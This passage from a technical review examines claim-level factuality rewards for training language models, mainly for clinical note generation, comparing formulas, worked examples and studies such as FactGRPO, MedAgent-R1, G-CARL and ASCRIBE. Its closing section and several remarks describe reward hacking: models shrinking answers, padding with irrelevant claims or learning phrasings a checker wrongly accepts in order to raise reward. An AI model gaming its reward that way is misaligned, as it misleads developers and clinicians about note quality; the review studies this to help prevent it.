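
A developer can make F1 stricter by giving precision more weight. The general form is

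F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

and under the same assumption a claim pays when p exceeds F/(1 + β²). With β = 0.5, the break-even point for the note in the table rises from 0.39 to 0.68. Jhaveri and colleagues mention reweighting the reward as a possible extension, to suit a clinic's preferences, but they do not test it.

FactGRPO's detail term works in the opposite direction. With λ = 0.1, the break-even point for the same note falls from 0.87 to 0.78.

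Of these rewards, only the sum has a break-even point that the developer sets directly and that stays fixed as the model improves. At ε = 1, a correct claim adds nothing to the reward and an incorrect one subtracts 1, so writing more claims can't increase the reward. Liu and Wang found that this setting made their model conservative and lowered its recall. A value of 0.6 gave the best trade-off between accuracy and recall.

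It is less clear how much the sum contributed to their main results. Their final model had a claim accuracy of 84.4% on FactBench, a set of hard questions from real users, and 65.9% on biographies, compared with 77.1% and 47.1% for FactGRPO. But the model had already reached 82.5% and 64.7% before training with the sum began. The stage just before that trained the model on pairs of answers that made the same claims with different confidence scores, teaching it to prefer the better-matched scores.

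Liu and Wang first tried to train accuracy and confidence together by adding 1 − (z − c)² to the reward for each claim, where c is the model's stated confidence. The model became overconfident, with about 95% of its scores above 0.9. They attribute this to the growing majority of correct claims, which makes high confidence easy to learn, and to the noise in comparing drafts that contain different claims. The joint reward also has an algebraic flaw. If a claim is correct with probability q and the model honestly states q, the expected reward is q² + 0.4. Every honestly labelled claim therefore earns a positive expected reward, even one that is certain to be false, so the 0.6 penalty no longer deters such claims. Accuracy on FactBench still rose under the joint reward, from 78.1% to as much as 83.9%, so this flaw did limited damage in practice.

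Attempting a missing item can't lower checklist recall, because a wrong attempt only changes the item from missing to contradicted. Checklist precision discourages unlikely guesses, because an attempt raises its expected value only if the chance of being right exceeds the current precision. For example, if an answer has 10 consistent items, 2 contradicted and 8 missing, and the two rewards have equal weight, attempting a missing item raises the expected total reward when its chance of being right is above about 50%. Neither reward penalizes a false claim about something not on the checklist.

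Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, with different weights and tested it on questions drawn from Wikipedia. The base model had a precision of 0.435 and a recall of 0.661.

- With the two checklist rewards alone, precision slipped to 0.424 and recall rose to 0.678.
- With the truthfulness reward alone, precision jumped to 0.724 and recall collapsed to 0.369.
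- With their preferred mixture, precision was 0.552 and recall 0.681.

### One update with three notes

The choice of formula can change which note training favours. Suppose the policy writes three notes for one visit, and the stored list holds 30 reference claims. Note A has 18 of 20 claims supported and a recall of 0.70. Note B has 10 of 10 supported and a recall of 0.40. Note C has 24 of 30 supported and a recall of 0.80. The table gives each note's reward, with its advantage in brackets.

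| Reward | Note A | Note B | Note C |
|---|---|---|---|
| S/T | 0.90 (0.00) | 1.00 (+0.10) | 0.80 (−0.10) |
| S/(T + 1) | 0.86 (+0.01) | 0.91 (+0.06) | 0.77 (−0.07) |
| Σ (z − 0.6) | 6.0 (+0.67) | 4.0 (−1.33) | 6.0 (+0.67) |
| 10 × F1 | 7.88 (+0.68) | 5.71 (−1.48) | 8.00 (+0.80) |
| 10 × F1, set to zero if F1 is below 0.6 | 7.88 (+2.58) | 0 (−5.29) | 8.00 (+2.71) |

With F1 as the reward, training reinforces note C the most, although it has six unsupported claims and the other two notes have two in total. Training makes note B less likely, even though it is the only note without an unsupported claim. Using precision as the reward reverses the order, so training favours note B, which leaves out 60% of the visit's content.

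Neither order is plainly wrong, because a clinician might well prefer deleting six statements to writing eighteen. But F1 gives an invented allergy the same weight as a missing remark about the weather, which a clinician would not do. The stricter F-score with β = 0.5 ranks note A first, at 0.85, ahead of C at 0.80 and B at 0.77. This is probably closer to the order most readers of a medical record would choose.

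The last row shows reward gating, an option that Jhaveri and colleagues tested. They give any note with an F1 below 0.6 a reward of zero, to discourage clearly poor drafts. In this example, the gate leaves the order of the drafts unchanged but makes all three advantages roughly three and a half times as large. A visit with one failing draft therefore weighs more heavily in training than a visit where all drafts pass.

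Some versions of GRPO, including the one Li and colleagues use, divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This would remove nearly all of the gate's effect here. The advantages would be +0.65, −1.41 and +0.77 without the gate and +0.69, −1.41 and +0.72 with it. The objective Jhaveri and colleagues print has no such division, so the larger updates may partly explain why their gated run needed two passes through the data instead of three.

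The gate is also a weak safeguard against unsupported claims. A note with half of its claims unsupported and a recall of 0.8 has an F1 of 0.62, which is above the 0.6 threshold, so it passes. The policy also learns nothing from a difficult visit if all three drafts score below 0.6.

### A minimum for every claim

Averages let good claims pay for bad ones. One way to stop this is to require every claim to pass. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, did so for a model that answers medical exam questions. It searches guidelines, a medical knowledge graph and research abstracts, then writes a short evidence summary with citations and a final answer. A small entailment model gives each claim in the summary the highest probability with which any of its cited passages supports it. The faithfulness reward is

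- the average of these probabilities, if every one of them exceeds 0.7
- −0.5, if any claim falls short or has no citation.

A correct answer earns 1 point only if the faithfulness reward is positive. The faithfulness reward also counts separately, with a weight of 0.5. Smaller terms reward relevant searches and penalise a large number of searches.

The gate matters because of how it ranks mixed results. Leaving out the search terms, and taking an average probability of 0.9 for summaries that pass, the totals are:

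| Answer and evidence summary | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, every claim passes | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Wrong answer, every claim passes | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer, at least one claim fails | −0.25 | 0.75 |

Without the gate, a correct answer with an invented justification beats a wrong answer with an honest one. With the gate it comes last.

The main result is a drop in fabrication, the share of claims that either lack a citation or cite passages that do not support them. Fabrication was 16.5% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6% but raised fabrication to 31.8%. The full reward brought fabrication down to 4.7%, with an accuracy of 75.1%. When Chen, Zhang and Cai removed only the gate, fabrication was 12.8%. The judge that measured fabrication was a different model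 from the one that supplied the reward, and physicians who checked its verdicts largely agreed with them, so the drop is unlikely to come only from the policy learning the quirks of the model that supplied its reward.

This design would be hard to apply to clinical notes, because a note contains many more claims than a short evidence summary. If each claim passes 90% of the time, independently of the others, a summary with five claims passes as a whole 59% of the time, but a note with thirty claims passes only 4% of the time. In a group of three such notes, all three would fail about 88% of the time, and the policy could not learn from that group because the notes would all get the same reward.

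When one note does pass, it is likely to be short. In the earlier example, only note B would escape the penalty. A longer evidence summary carries the same risk, but in *MedAgent-R1* the need for a correct answer gives the model a reason to keep gathering evidence. A note has no final answer to provide that incentive. A minimum might still suit a few high-risk kinds of claim, such as allergies and doses, with an ordinary average for the rest.

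### Relevant claims up to a target

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARL*, took a milder approach for a model that answers patients' questions in plain language about medical reports they upload as images. Their grounded claim reward counts a claim as valid only if it is both supported and relevant to the report or the question. This keeps the model from inflating its precision by padding answers with true but general medical facts.

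If V of an answer's T claims are valid, the reward is the harmonic mean of

precision = V/T and coverage = min(1, V/K)

where K is the number of valid claims expected of an informative answer. A language model sets K separately for each case.

The cap on coverage changes the model's incentive once an answer has K valid claims. Before that point, the algebra is the same as for F1, and another claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being valid is above half the current reward. After it, more valid claims add nothing to coverage, so another claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being valid is above roughly the current precision. The reward thus encourages the model to add claims to a thin answer without padding one that already has K valid claims. If K were 20 for the three notes above, and all their supported claims were relevant, note A would score 0.90, note C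 0.89 and note B 0.67.

But K only counts claims and does not specify which ones the answer needs. A second reward does this with a checklist for each case, which a language model drafts and clinicians revise. Each item is weighted by importance, from 4 or 5 for essential points down to negative values for pitfalls such as ignoring the patient's main worry. This is attractive for clinical notes because a patient's allergy could count several times as much as their commute. It also requires clinicians to review a checklist for every training case, which is work that the dialogue-based reward avoids.

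*G-CARL* uses a lenient support rule. A claim passes if the retrieved medical texts support it or are consistent with it. If the texts do not address the claim, it can still pass if it is established medical consensus. That may be reasonable for general explanations, but a clinical note needs a stricter rule that requires the transcript to support each claim.

In *G-CARL*, training Qwen3-VL-8B with the full reward raised claim precision from 93.5% to 96.6% and the share of checklist items covered from 60.7% to 72.2%. A reward based on a judge's overall grade reached 95.9% and 65.5%. The claim reward accounts for only part of the gain in precision, since the checklist and format rewards reached 95.4% without it. When the researchers kept the claim reward but removed the retrieved evidence, the checker had to rely on its own medical knowledge and precision fell to 94.3%, which was apparently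 worse than having no checker. *G-CARL* reports no error margins, and the test set has 250 cases, so differences of about one point are uncertain.

### Ranking texts before training

The earlier methods did not compute rewards during training. Developers sampled texts from the model, scored their claims, and stored the results as examples of better and worse texts. The usual training method was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model on pairs of texts by minimising

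loss = −log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

where y⁺ is the preferred text, y⁻ is the rejected one, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred text more probable, relative to the starting model, and the rejected text less so. As in the KL penalty, β sets the pull back towards π₀.

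FactTune, from *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), is the simplest version. It samples several answers to each prompt, forms every possible pair, and marks the answer with the higher truthfulness score in each pair as preferred. One variant takes the score from FActScore, and another uses the model's own confidence, without outside evidence.

*FLAME* (2024) first separates prompts that need factual answers from those that don't. For factual prompts, it fine-tunes the model on the model's own answers, because human-written answers can contain facts the model has not learned and so train it to guess. It then ranks the answers in each pair by S/T. For other prompts, it ranks answers by how well they follow the instruction.

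Ranking two texts keeps their order but discards the difference between their scores. If the three notes above were ranked by F1, C would beat A by 0.12 points and B by 2.29 points, but DPO would treat both pairs the same. Ranking by precision would also keep its bias towards short texts. Chen and colleagues tried to limit both effects when they built a DPO baseline for FactGRPO. They kept a pair only if the precisions differed by more than 0.1 and the lengths by no more than about 10%. No pair from the three notes would meet both conditions.

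*FactAlign* (2024) replaces preference pairs with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each text. An answer is desirable if its F1, with 100 supported claims as full recall, exceeds the model's own average. *FactAlign* also labels single sentences, which are desirable if the evidence supports a large enough share of their claims. *Mask-DPO* (2025) keeps the pairs but learns only from the correct sentences of the preferred text and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. Both methods make better use of claim verdicts than a single score per text does, because a false sentence no longer gets credit for being in a good answer.

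Stored examples become outdated as the model changes, because it stops writing the kind of text they contain and its new mistakes go uncorrected. *FactAlign* reduces this problem by periodically drawing fresh samples. GRPO avoids it by scoring new drafts at every step.

Chen and colleagues compared the two routes, DPO and FactGRPO, using the same starting model and training questions. Both raised precision by almost the same amount, from 45.0% to 67.8% with DPO and 68.1% with FactGRPO, averaged over six test sets. But a judge of overall quality preferred the DPO model's answers to the starting model's only 37.8% of the time, compared with 54.4% for FactGRPO. The DPO pairs reflected only precision, while the FactGRPO reward also included relevance. Most of the gap seems to come from the relevance term, because a GRPO run rewarded only for precision won 43.5% of comparisons.

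Li and colleagues offer a cleaner test because they used their checklist and truthfulness rewards with both DPO and GRPO, starting from a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model. On the Wikipedia questions, DPO reached a precision of 0.584 and a recall of 0.505, while GRPO reached 0.597 and 0.663. In this experiment, scoring during training, as GRPO does, greatly improved recall but barely changed precision. Amatya and colleagues, who retrained one model with several of these methods, found little difference between the two approaches.

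Chen and colleagues needed fewer verdicts to score answers during training with GRPO than to build the preference pairs for DPO. GRPO used four answers to each of about 4,000 questions, or about 16,000 answers in all, while for DPO they scored ten answers per question, or about 40,000.

The main difficulty is checking speed, because GRPO cannot update the model until the current verdicts arrive, whereas stored examples can be checked on any schedule. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes per answer, so checking 16,000 answers one after another would have taken 22 days. Chen and colleagues ran the extraction, search and checking steps in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds per answer, or less than a day in total. This faster checker used 32 high-end H100 processors, in addition to the 40 that trained the model and generated its answers. The DPO training run used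 16.

Li and colleagues moved the time-consuming searches to the preparation stage. Building the checklists and training the truthfulness model took 20 hours. Computing the rewards then took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. They report a 5.4-fold saving, but the two times differ by a factor of 8.3. The time saved exceeds the preparation time after about 78 steps, and later runs can reuse the checklists and model.

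Training on clinical notes avoids the expense of searching for evidence. Jhaveri and colleagues trained their model on one A100 processor, which is older than the H100. GPT-4o extracted the claims, so much of the computing ran on outside servers, and the developer would pay for each request.

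## Do claim-level rewards reduce unsupported statements in clinical notes?

The direct evidence comes from two experiments with conflicting results. Jhaveri and colleagues report that training with a claim-level reward cut the share of unsupported claims by about a third. Kalavantavanich and colleagues trained another model with a similar reward, and its notes covered much more of each visit but were no better supported. In both experiments, language models counted the errors. Clinicians have counted errors before and after related kinds of training, but only in discharge instructions and radiology reports.

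### One model and 1,000 conversations

Jhaveri and colleagues at Oracle Health AI trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, on 800 conversations and tested it on another 200. They took all 1,000 from a larger collection, which they credit to a project that generated dialogues from existing clinical notes, so the conversations are probably synthetic. During training, GPT-4o extracted and checked the claims, and the reward was based on claim F1.

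| Model | Claim precision | Claim recall | Claim F1 | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 84.4% | 64.6% | 0.732 | 15.6% |
| After three passes through the data | 89.9% | 69.2% | 0.782 | 10.1% |
| After two passes, with the reward gate | 89.9% | 68.9% | 0.780 | 10.1% |

Recall rose as well, so the model did not gain precision by writing less. The paper does not report how many claims the notes contain. If the number of supported claims grew in proportion to recall, a note with 30 claims would have stayed about the same length, and its unsupported claims would have fallen from 4.7 to about 3.1.

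The 5.5-point gain in precision is unlikely to be due to chance. If precision varies between notes with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an average over 200 notes has a standard error of 0.7 points. The gated and ungated runs also ended at almost the same precision.

The benefit of the 0.6 reward gate is less certain. Jhaveri and colleagues credit it with saving one pass through the data, but they report no result for an ungated run stopped after two passes, which might have scored just as well.

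### A metric that was also the reward

GPT-4o supplied both the training reward and the test scores, and no clinician read the notes. The higher scores show that the model learned to pass GPT-4o's checks, which probably overlaps with being faithful to the conversation but is not the same thing. If the model learned a phrasing that GPT-4o wrongly accepts, the mistake would raise both the reward and the test score.

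The prompt states that the note will receive an F1 score against a list of required facts, and that the model's goal is to maximise this score. The untrained model received the same prompt, so the comparison is fair, but few clinics would use such a prompt. It also asks for "guideline-aligned decision support for healthcare professionals". A model that follows this request may add recommendations that nobody made during the visit, which the checker should mark as unsupported. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to ignore the request. Deleting the request might have had the same effect without any training, but Jhaveri and colleagues used only this prompt.

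In a second evaluation, Jhaveri and colleagues gave GPT-5 pairs of notes that the untrained and trained models had written from conversations in ACI-Bench, a public benchmark not used in training. GPT-5 listed the hallucinations and omissions in each note and chose the better note on four criteria. It found fewer hallucinations and omissions in the trained model's notes, and preferred them more often for completeness and brevity. On factuality, it preferred the two models about equally often. Their abstract nevertheless lists factuality among the criteria on which the trained model did better.

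The even result on factuality is informative because the comparison may have favoured the trained model. The published prompt labels the notes "Base" and "GRPO", so GPT-5 could identify which note came from the model with extra training. The prompt also always puts the base note first, and LLM judges can be sensitive to order.

The lower hallucination count is compatible with the even preference. Claim precision rose by only about two points on ACI-Bench, and removing one trivial invented detail may not lead the judge to rate a note as more factual. The paper shows the hallucination counts only as a smoothed curve, so the size of the difference is hard to estimate.

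Jhaveri and colleagues call their gains a conservative lower bound because their conversations were clean and their starting model was already good. By that reasoning, messier conversations should produce larger gains, but precision did not improve in the Thai experiment, which used real, colloquial speech.

### Five rewards for Thai outpatient notes

Kalavantavanich and colleagues, most of whom work at the Thai company Looloo Health, used 400 outpatient visits whose participants had consented to the research. Human annotators transcribed the conversations, which average 328 words. The researchers trained Gemma-4-E4B on 300 of the visits and used 50 for validation and 50 for testing.

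Their method, ASCRIBE, has the model list the facts of the visit before writing the note. The model gives each fact a short supporting passage from the transcript and one of six levels of clinical significance. For example, the chief complaint is "diagnosis-impacting", a drug allergy is "required", and the doctor's explanation of why antibiotics won't help is "irrelevant". The prompt can be used without training, or developers can train the model on a weighted sum of five rewards:

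- **Completeness (weight 4):** the share of reference facts that the note entails.
- **Factual grounding (weight 3):** the share of the note's statements that the transcript supports.
- **Format (weight 3):** whether the note has the required structure.
- **Fact list (weight 2):** the F1 score of the model's list against the reference facts.
- **Significance (weight 1):** the share of listed facts with the correct level.

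Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the reference facts. The model being trained wrote eight drafts per visit, and Grok-4.3 judged them to compute the reward. For testing, the researchers used the same instructions but switched to GPT-5 for grounding and GPT-5.4-mini for completeness. This is a better safeguard than using one checker throughout, because learning to exploit a quirk of Grok-4.3 should not raise test scores, although exploiting a flaw in the shared instructions still could.

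The weights can reward adding doubtful statements. Suppose a note has about as many statements as there are reference facts, and the model could add one that would cover a new fact. Counting only the completeness and grounding rewards, adding it raises the expected reward if its chance of being supported is above three sevenths of the note's current precision. For a note with 87% precision, that threshold is about 37%.

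ASCRIBE's precision is not directly comparable with Jhaveri and colleagues' because ASCRIBE's judge scores whole statements, so a statement with four details fails if one is unsupported. The choice of judge also affects the results. In Fox and colleagues' audit of commercial scribes, two families of models were given the same strict instruction, and one flagged 54.8% of the sampled notes while the other flagged 27.8%.

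The grounding judge's instructions are also looser than the rule in the main text, which counts inferred content as unsupported. They allow an inference in the Assessment if several pieces of evidence strongly support it. Doses, causes and negative findings need firmer support, and something the transcript doesn't mention never counts as denied.

### How well the checkers agreed with a physician

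One board-certified Thai physician checked the judges on 23 other visits. GPT-5's grounding judgments matched the physician's on 88.8% of 240 statements. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.696. GPT-5.4-mini's completeness judgments matched the physician's on 88.3% of 571 facts, with a kappa of 0.763.

The published rates are detailed enough to recover the individual counts for grounding:

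| | GPT-5 accepted | GPT-5 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Physician accepted | 168 | 21 |
| Physician rejected | 6 | 45 |

GPT-5 missed few unsupported statements, but nearly a third of the 66 statements it rejected were in fact supported. At these error rates, fully supported notes would score about 89% on precision. The untrained and trained Gemma models scored between 75% and 88%, so false alarms may account for much of their apparent error.

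The rate of false alarms must also depend on how a note is written, since GPT-5.4's notes scored 95.2%. A model could therefore gain or lose a few points by phrasing supported statements differently. The validation cannot rule this out because it used one physician and few visits, and it did not test Grok-4.3, the judge that supplied the training reward.

The reference facts were reasonably complete. The physician judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro's list fully captured 92.3% of the facts in a hand-made list for the same 23 visits. But the completeness score gives every fact equal weight, including facts that ASCRIBE would label irrelevant. In one printed example, the reference list includes the fact that the patient had no further questions.

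### The choice of baseline decides the result

Kalavantavanich and colleagues also trained Gemma with a reward that combines only completeness and grounding, modelled on the one Jhaveri and colleagues used. The table shows the results on the 50 test visits. All training used real conversations.

| Training of Gemma-4-E4B | Prompt | Precision | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 84.7% | 38.4% |
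| Supervised fine-tuning | Standard | 75.1% | 46.6% |
| Completeness and grounding rewards | Standard | 83.5% | 61.4% |
| None | ASCRIBE | 87.0% | 44.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | ASCRIBE | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| Completeness and grounding rewards | ASCRIBE | 84.8% | 61.8% |
| All five ASCRIBE rewards | ASCRIBE | 87.1% | 62.1% |

Training with the claim-level reward leaves fewer unsupported statements than supervised fine-tuning, but it doesn't clearly improve on the untrained model. With the standard prompt, 16.5% of statements are unsupported, compared with 24.9% after fine-tuning and 15.3% without training. With the full ASCRIBE reward, the share is 12.9%, compared with 20.7% after fine-tuning and 13.0% for the untrained model given the same prompt as ASCRIBE.

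Supervised fine-tuning is a sensible baseline for a clinic choosing how to train a model. But testing whether the reward itself reduces unsupported statements requires a comparison with the untrained model, and in this experiment the reward did not reduce them. The results do not show that the reward harms precision either, because with only 50 test visits, differences of about one point are well within chance.

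The reward greatly improved completeness. With the standard prompt, completeness on the three most important levels of fact rose from 46.6% to 70.3%, so the longer notes did not add only minor details. The claim-level reward also did better than a reward for similarity to a reference note, measured by comparing the notes' embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. With the similarity reward, completeness reached only 48.8% and precision fell to 81.4%.

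Training on synthetic conversations instead of real ones raised completeness further, to 64.9%, with a precision of 86.0%. Training on both gave similar completeness (64.4%) but lower precision (83.2%).

Several differences could explain why precision rose in the Oracle experiment but not in this one. Gemma's first notes covered only 38.4% of the facts, compared with 64.6% for Llama's, so adding content was the easiest way for Gemma to earn more reward. Llama's notes may also have contained more errors that were easy to remove, because its prompt included a request for decision support. Finally, Jhaveri and colleagues tested with the checker that had supplied the reward, while Kalavantavanich and colleagues used different checkers. Neither experiment tests these explanations separately.

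### More unsupported statements at the same rate

A fuller note with the same precision contains more unsupported statements. If the number of supported statements grows in proportion to completeness, then

unsupported statements ∝ completeness × (1 − precision) / precision

Suppose the untrained Gemma, given the standard prompt, writes a note with 17 supported and 3 unsupported statements. After training on completeness and grounding, it would write about 27 supported and 5 unsupported statements for the same visit. With the ASCRIBE prompt, training with the full reward would change the counts from about 20 supported and 3 unsupported to about 27 and 4.

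These estimates are rough because a trained model might fit more facts into each statement or repeat itself. In one printed example, the model trained on completeness and grounding writes twice that the throat has no pus.

Two notes with the same precision aren't necessarily equally safe. The longer one contains more errors, the clinician must find each of them in more text, and one missed error can do harm. Many clinicians would probably still accept two more errors in exchange for ten more useful statements, because finding a missing fact means recalling the visit, while an error is at least visible on the page.

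The example notes contain errors that a completeness score cannot detect. In one visit, a factory worker with dizziness and a headache confirms normal strength in the arms and legs. The note from the model trained with all five rewards lists strength as abnormal in the history and normal in the examination. The completeness judge still gave it credit for recording normal strength. The same judge gave no credit to a note by Gemini 3.1 Pro that said the patient denied limb weakness.

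This contradiction matters because new weakness with dizziness and a headache can be a sign of stroke. The grounding reward should penalise the false statement, but that is only one of seven statements in the note.

In another visit, the patient says their cough is dry. The model trained on completeness and grounding writes that the patient was unsure whether it was dry, but said it was dry.

### Rewarding medical terms instead of claims

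Olev and Alumäe (2026) used a simpler reward in *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations*. Their systems won both tracks of a challenge to write SOAP notes from recordings without an intermediate transcript. They first fine-tuned two versions of Voxtral, an open speech model, on reference notes, then applied DAPO, a variant of GRPO designed to make training on long texts more stable.

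The reward was the challenge's own metric, an F1 score for the overlap in medical terms between the generated note and a reference note. Computing it doesn't require a language model to extract and check claims, but, as with ROUGE, a false statement can still contain matching terms.

Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's term F1 on recordings from 0.496 to 0.547, and the larger model's on transcripts from 0.537 to 0.576. The challenge organisers had another model, Gemma 4 31B, split the submitted notes into claims and check them against the true transcripts. On 600 synthetic test conversations, it classed 0.08% of the larger TalTech system's claims as hallucinated and another 0.16% as contradicted, compared with 0.25% and 0.27% for the smaller system. The larger system had the lowest hallucination rate of all the entries.

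This shows that a model trained on a term-matching reward can still write well-supported notes. The notes were of ordinary length, just under 300 words, and term precision stayed above recall, which suggests that the model did not get its reward by listing every plausible condition.

Olev and Alumäe report the judge's scores for the finished systems but not for the fine-tuned models before reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning reduced hallucinations. The hallucination rate could have risen during reinforcement learning and still been the lowest in the challenge.

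They also point out that, across 21 entries, those with a higher term F1 tended to have a lower hallucination rate (rank correlation −0.93). This correlation compares stronger and weaker systems, so it does not show how hallucinations change when training raises one system's term F1.

Synthetic conversations may also explain part of the low error rate. Doctors found an error rate of 1.47% in Asgari and colleagues' study, about 18 times that of the larger TalTech system, although the two studies used different units and reviewers.

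TalTech also tried a version of the smaller system that, like ASCRIBE, wrote a table of facts before the note. Its hallucination rate was 0.39%, compared with 0.25% without the table. Precision did improve with the fact list in ASCRIBE's experiment, perhaps because the prompt also told the model to base every statement on a listed fact.

### What clinicians found when they counted errors

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful human count of unsupported statements. The researchers used real hospital records and had models turn the summary of a hospital stay into discharge instructions for the patient. An automatic detector marked unsupported content in the first draft, and the model revised the draft to remove it. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer the revised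 version. Automatic checks of small pieces of content therefore determine which text the training favours, although this is not strictly a claim-level reward.

Two clinicians marked the errors independently, without knowing which model had written each text, and then resolved their disagreements. The table shows the totals for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same starting model that Jhaveri and colleagues used.

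| Method | Absent from the source | Contradicts the source | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Detector and revision, without training | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Preference training on the revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 |

In this study, training on automatic checks reduced unsupported statements compared with the untrained model, and clinicians confirmed the reduction. They also rated the trained model's texts as more relevant (3.90 versus 3.23), so the model probably did not just leave out difficult content. Fine-tuning on clinicians' own texts nearly doubled the errors, which agrees with the drop in precision in the Thai experiment.

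But the reduction was entirely in invented content, and contradictions stayed at eight. The detector used for the preference pairs links medical concepts in the source and the summary, so it can miss contradictions, which often mention a concept that appears in both. That may not fully explain the result, since revising drafts with the same detector, without training, left only one contradiction.

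The totals are also small. If errors occurred independently, 29 and 15 would be about two standard errors apart. The 15 comes from the best training variant, so the comparison probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat. With a smaller Llama model, the count fell from 26 to 13, but with Gemma-3-4B it fell only from 15 to 13. A single clinician counted the errors for these two models.

An older experiment on radiology reports shows that reducing one kind of unsupported statement can leave a text worse overall. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) tried to train a model to stop referring to earlier scans that it had no information about. Experts reviewed reports on 33 imaging studies. Before preference training, 33% of the reports mentioned an earlier exam, and 64% contained a clinically significant error.

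Two of the three training settings cut mentions of earlier exams to 18% of reports, but the share of reports with a significant error rose from 64% to 85% in one (about 28 reports instead of 21) and to 70% in the other. The third setting reduced mentions less, to 24%, and left significant errors at 64%. With so few reports, the increases could partly be chance, but a test that counted only mentions of earlier exams would have missed them.

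### Small trained models against large prompted ones

A hospital that needs to keep patient data in house might train a small model. Otherwise, it could give a stronger model a better prompt.

On the Thai test visits, GPT-5.4 with the ASCRIBE prompt and no training produced better supported notes than Gemma trained with all five rewards. Its precision was 95.2%, compared with 87.1% for Gemma, so 4.8% of its statements were unsupported instead of 12.9%. Gemma's notes were slightly more complete (62.1% compared with 59.6%), but both models covered 71.2% of the facts in the three most important levels. By the earlier estimate, GPT-5.4 would write about one unsupported statement for a visit where the trained Gemma writes four.

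The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the judges came from the same company as GPT-5.4 and could score its style more highly. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same prompt reached 86.9% precision and 54.8% completeness. The trained Gemma therefore matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on precision but fell well short of GPT-5.4.

Seethakantha and colleagues found the opposite order. In the discharge instructions, GPT-5 with an ordinary prompt made 36 errors, the untrained Llama model made 29, and the trained Llama made 15. Their results do not include the length of the texts, so GPT-5 may have made more errors because it wrote more. They also did not give GPT-5 the detector's feedback, which reduced the untrained Llama's errors to 22.

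A model can also use claim verdicts to correct a note it has already written. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari et al., 2026) compared a fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B with GPT-4.1, now an older model, on 250 synthetic visits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked every draft for unsupported claims, missing facts and poor structure. Each model then revised the faulty sections, writing up to three drafts in all. The study used no reinforcement learning.

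On average, 98.4% of the small model's claims were acceptable, compared with 99.2% of GPT-4.1's. The difference was larger for critical hallucinations, the most dangerous errors. The judge found 13 in the small model's notes, one in GPT-4.1's, and 10 in the collection's own reference notes.

These percentages are based on a lenient definition of fabrication. Fatehi and colleagues do not count an unsupported negative finding as a fabrication if it follows ordinary documentation practice. For example, "no known allergies" might not be counted even if nobody asked about allergies.

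Revision reduced the small model's critical hallucinations from a total of 26 in its first drafts to 6 after up to five drafts per visit, without any change to the model's parameters. Completeness rose by 12.7 percentage points over the same rounds. But the judge whose feedback guided the revisions also measured the results, which is the same weakness as in Jhaveri and colleagues' test.

The judge's verdicts also showed which notes needed a stronger model. Within three drafts, the small model produced passing notes for 188 of the 250 visits. Sending the other 62 to GPT-4.1 brought the total to 249, compared with 246 when GPT-4.1 handled every visit. GPT-4.1's provider blocked two transcripts that mentioned trauma and self-harm, and the small model produced acceptable notes for both.

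This arrangement requires running the checker on every note, whereas a reward needs it only during training. In this study, checking the notes cost more than generating them. The checker also ran on an outside server, so the transcripts still left the local machine. A hospital that wants to keep all patient data in house would have to run the checker locally as well.

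## How can a model raise the reward without writing a better text?

Training can sometimes raise a model's reward without improving its text, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. With rewards for supported claims or sentences, four shortcuts keep appearing: the model writes less, adds true but irrelevant claims, copies its source, or writes sentences that say too little to be wrong. These shortcuts work even when the checker judges every claim or sentence correctly, so a more accurate checker would not remove them. Exploiting a checker's mistakes is a separate problem. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-domain question answering.

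### Writing less

Rewarding precision alone favours short texts. A model can raise its precision without learning anything new by dropping the claims it is least likely to get right. Developers want some of these omissions, because each dropped guess may mean one fewer error. Omission becomes a shortcut to a higher reward when the model also drops correct and useful claims.

Before they began reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the most precise answer to each. Averaged over six test sets, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Selecting for precision may not be the only cause, since the prompt that produced the answers included an example of leaving out uncertain details.

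Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report a far more drastic case in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They gave models a question with a few retrieved passages and rewarded the share of sentences that the passages supported. After GRPO without a KL penalty, Qwen3.5-9B's average answer on ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions, shrank from 74 words to 14, while its reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100. The shorter answers also left out correct answers, as exact match, the share of expected short answers that appear in the text, fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

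The usual remedy is to reward content as well as precision. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a question-answering model with separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. Without the completeness reward, the average answer shrank from 102 words to 94, and the answers were accurate but left out relevant information. The recall term in claim F1 similarly penalizes omissions, and recall rose in both clinical experiments that used claim-level rewards.

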